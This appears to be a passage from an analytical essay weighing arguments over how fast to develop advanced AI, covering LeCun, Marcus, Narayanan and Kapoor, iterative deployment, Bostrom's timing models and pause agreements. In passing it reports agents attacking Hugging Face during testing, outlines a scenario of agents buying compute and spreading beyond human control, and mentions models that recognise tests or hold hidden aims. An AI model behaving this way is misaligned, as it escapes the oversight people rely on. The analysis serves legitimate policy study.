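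In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current approach in three to five years. Nobody can check that forecast before 2028. Even if he is right, AGI could still arrive early, because a replacement that learned as efficiently as people do might improve very quickly. His objection applies more strongly to HLMI, which includes physical work, than to definitions that leave it out.

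Marcus thinks the missing part is reliable reasoning with abstract rules and explicit facts. A child who understands addition can apply it to numbers of any size, but a neural network may do well on familiar cases and fail on unusual ones. He wants to combine neural networks with the older kind of program that manipulates symbols according to rules.

Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has turned out to be a poor description of progress. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the idea that these models can't handle unfamiliar problems, although the benchmark's games have fixed rules. Marcus's forecast for 2025 about the ten tasks he set with Miles Brundage was much more accurate. Their agreement runs until the end of 2027, and success on eight of the tasks by then would count clearly against him.

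Success by a mixed system would be harder to interpret. The recent mathematical results used Lean, a symbolic program. Marcus could reasonably say that he recommended this kind of combination, while an AI company could reply that a language model did most of the creative work. To test his theory, he would need to say in advance how much outside software a language model may use before it counts as a hybrid.

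### Which premises they reject

LeCun and Marcus mainly dispute that AI could exceed human intelligence soon, at least if it is based on language models. People who share this view can still disagree about what to do. Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, while LeCun opposed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in capability, and they accept that models may be misaligned in ways that tests miss. But they reject the premise that waiting does less harm than it prevents, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and weaken defences. They also doubt that one failure would be irreversible, since they expect people to keep several layers of control outside the model. A critic objects in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will keep resembling earlier technologies, but may still agree with their policies for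 fear that a slowdown would weaken defences while adversaries advance.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides thought AI would probably remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that match top humans at virtually everything people can do, but work faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the view of AI as a normal technology would have proved wrong.

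Both sides thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so Astra's result doesn't favor either view. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that look doubtful, though people guided much of the work. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

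Their agreement on policy doesn't depend on those dates. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who can follow the technology. They agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, that nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about what happens as systems become much more capable than people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect outside controls to fail at that point and consider alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep working if companies invest enough in them.

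## The case for building on

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI partly because they expect slow change. Other people expect superhuman AI within years and still want companies to keep building it. Some of them think developers learn to make AI safe by releasing it in stages. Others emphasise how many people would die of disease during a delay, or expect any pause to fail.

### Learning from each release

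OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases gradually stronger models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next one. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued that this gives people and governments time to adapt. It also wanted to avoid situations where developers have only one chance to get something right.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that people quickly get used to each advance and that progress is "one smooth curve". He expected 2026 to bring systems that could find new insights, which looks right after the year's results in mathematics. But he wanted developers to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He therefore relies on society's ability to adapt to lost jobs and new tools, and doesn't claim that releasing models will solve alignment.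 In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi replies that things will not be fine by default.

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They pointed out that developers can read and change every number in a network and test the network as often as they like. Nobody can do this with a human brain, yet parents and schools still manage to pass on values.

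Later evidence supports part of this, since researchers can edit a model's internal patterns and train away some kinds of misbehaviour. But nobody can yet rule out that a model has a hidden aim, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite their training. None of these failures was a takeover, so they don't refute the 1% estimate, but they do suggest that "easy" is wrong, at least for agents working on long tasks.

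Learning from failure works only if people survive the failure and can correct it. Suppose each release has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If developers learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 10%. About half of that risk comes from the first release, before developers have learned anything.

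Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a failure that might be hard to reverse, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Withdrawing a product would not stop agents already running elsewhere. Releasing models gradually would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because it happened during testing.

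Slowing down doesn't automatically solve this problem either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that part of the danger comes from each gain in capability, however quickly developers make it. The paper calls this step hazard. If the hazards of all the steps add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

The paper cites an example from the AI Futures Project with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which makes H about 1.39. If all of that were step hazard, spreading the same gains over twice as many months would leave the chance at 75%. Using the extra time to halve the hazard of every step would lower the chance to 50%. The benefit of both iterative deployment and a slower pace therefore depends on how much developers learn between steps.

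### What a year of delay costs

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying powerful AI would mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the people alive.

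A simple case shows what a delay would have to achieve. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or prevent every later death. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone if companies launch it now, and let d be the amount by which a year of safety work would lower that chance. A living person survives with probability 1 − p if the launch is now, and 0.9925 × (1 − p + d) if it is a year later. Waiting is better when

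d > 0.0076 × (1 − p)

If p is small, the year of delay must lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If p is 50%, 0.38 points is enough, because an immediate launch would have saved only half of those who die during that year.

| Assumptions | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and p is small | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and p is 50% | 0.38 points |
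| AI would prevent only half of deaths, and p is small | 0.38 points |
| As in the first row, but nine future people count for each living person | 0.075 points |
| As in the fourth row, but other dangers have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending humanity, and AI would remove them | 0.175 points |

Whether to delay AI depends heavily on whether future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from ever living and a delay would not. If we count millions of future people for each person alive today, the deaths during a one-year delay hardly affect the decision. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper deliberately considers only people already alive.

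Even if doctors needed ten years after the launch to end death, a one-year delay would still add a year of deaths, a decade later. The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay would be much smaller if the benefits were only partial. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for their disease that didn't reverse ageing might give them ten more years. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person, so the required reduction would be roughly 0.19 percentage points. A delay would also do less harm if medical researchers could make much of the same progress with existing AI.

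Whether a year's delay could lower the risk enough depends on how large the risk is. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, no delay could lower the risk by the required 0.75 percentage points, because the whole risk is smaller than that. If the experts' estimate is right, a year's delay would have to remove about a quarter of the risk.

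Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay would have to remove about 7% of it to be worthwhile. At Irving's 50%, removing less than 1% would be enough. People who value living and future people in the same way can therefore disagree about a delay if their estimates of the risk differ.

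### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then raise average life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever p is below 97%. With only 20 extra years of life, the limit would be 33%.

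This compares launching now with never launching, and the average can favour an extreme gamble. At a 96% risk, the launch would probably kill everyone, but the small chance of 1,400 years of life still raises the average. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he adds risk aversion in a later version.

His more useful model asks how long to wait. The best delay is

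t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
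|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If it is slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

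The short delays depend partly on a questionable death rate. Bostrom sets the annual rate, m₀, at 2.5%, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. But the actual rate is about 0.75%, since most people are young and will die much later. If the starting risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, which would shorten the delay somewhat but still leave it far longer than 8 months.

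The model's result also depends on how much people value later years. With a 50% starting risk and safety work that cuts it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until superhuman systems are possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system. In most of his models of this stage, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He also models a series of safety tests, where the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

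This approach is better than choosing a fixed date, but it requires developers to keep a dangerous system contained while they study it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that they can't yet rely on containment. The approach also assumes that the tests are informative, which is doubtful for a model that recognises when someone is testing it.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that a full answer would have to include what he left out. The most important omission is future generations.

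### Would a pause fail or backfire?

The US government's main objection to a pause is competition with China. Axios quotes the Treasury's position in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump opposes a slowdown for the same reason, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. That same month, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reports. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which suggests he would leave such decisions to each company.

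Many Americans have different priorities from their government. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% said the opposite. That doesn't answer the objection, because a slowdown could fail even if most people wanted it.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept a more useful one later. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially under a global agreement that left nowhere for development to continue. These are all plausible, but he gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

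Another worry is that unused compute would accumulate. If the world's stock of compute kept doubling every seven months through a two-year pause, it would grow about elevenfold, and developers could make a very large jump as soon as the pause ended. In 2023 OpenAI gave a similar reason for preferring to reach AGI early, when less spare compute would be available for a sudden advance. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, and a pause agreement could also limit chips.

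Growing compute also makes cheating harder to catch in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between a leader and a follower. At the start, a party that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of full compliance, it would need fewer than 6, so inspectors would have less than half as long to detect the violation and respond. In the baseline case, the latest review date the agreement can support is about 19 months after it begins, or 25 to 26 months with matched safety research.

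The same model gives these chances of a global catastrophe, depending on how long AI would take to become vastly more capable at full speed.

| What the leader and follower do | Full-speed development takes 18 months | Full-speed development takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
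| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how dangerous a race would be, so someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to accept them. Still, the ranking is a useful reply to the Treasury, because even if the follower never pauses, the leader can reduce the risk by doing safety work for up to about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Bostrom also finds such a pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself. But he says today's leads are only a few months, and a government might fear losing the lead more than it values the reduction in risk.

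Supporters of coordinated pacing accept much of the competition argument. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Clark reproduces, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so its signatories want tools for slowing everyone down together. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

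The philosopher Toby Ord thinks long, patient work can produce ways to check compliance. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, he described how people planning arms control realised that a country could cut its weapons in half in view of the other side's spy planes. AI is harder to check, since spy planes can't photograph what a chip is calculating. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check that the largest data centres were idle during a short pause. Such inspections could reveal a huge training run, but they would not stop researchers from improving algorithms in private.

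The difficulty of checking is therefore a good reason to doubt that an agreement signed tomorrow would last many years, but a much weaker reason to oppose developing tools for checking or agreeing to a short pause with an early review date.

### What pace researchers prefer

AI researchers disagree about the best pace of progress. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace and colleagues report that 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival can't explain the preference for speed.

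Later surveys show more support for slowing down, but their questions were different. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. Someone who liked the current pace could also say that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible.

Playtech reports that almost 40% of respondents in the October Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping. This is probably the same poll, and the difference would then be the people who want a complete stop. The year's incidents may well have changed researchers' minds, but these surveys can't show how many, because their questions and samples differ.

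People may prefer a slower pace for reasons other than a fear of extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that their answers were very different from public warnings about extinction.

Many researchers also have both hopes and fears about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

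Amodei expects AI to transform medicine and also wants laws that could hold back the next model. Altman's statements are similarly mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade. By September he was calling for a slower pace.

These positions are consistent, because the greater the benefits, the more we lose by delaying and the more a catastrophe would destroy. Bostrom finds that once life after a successful launch is good enough, making it a thousand times better barely changes the best launch date. Someone who shares all of Amodei's hopes for medicine still has to estimate how much safer another year's delay would make the launch.
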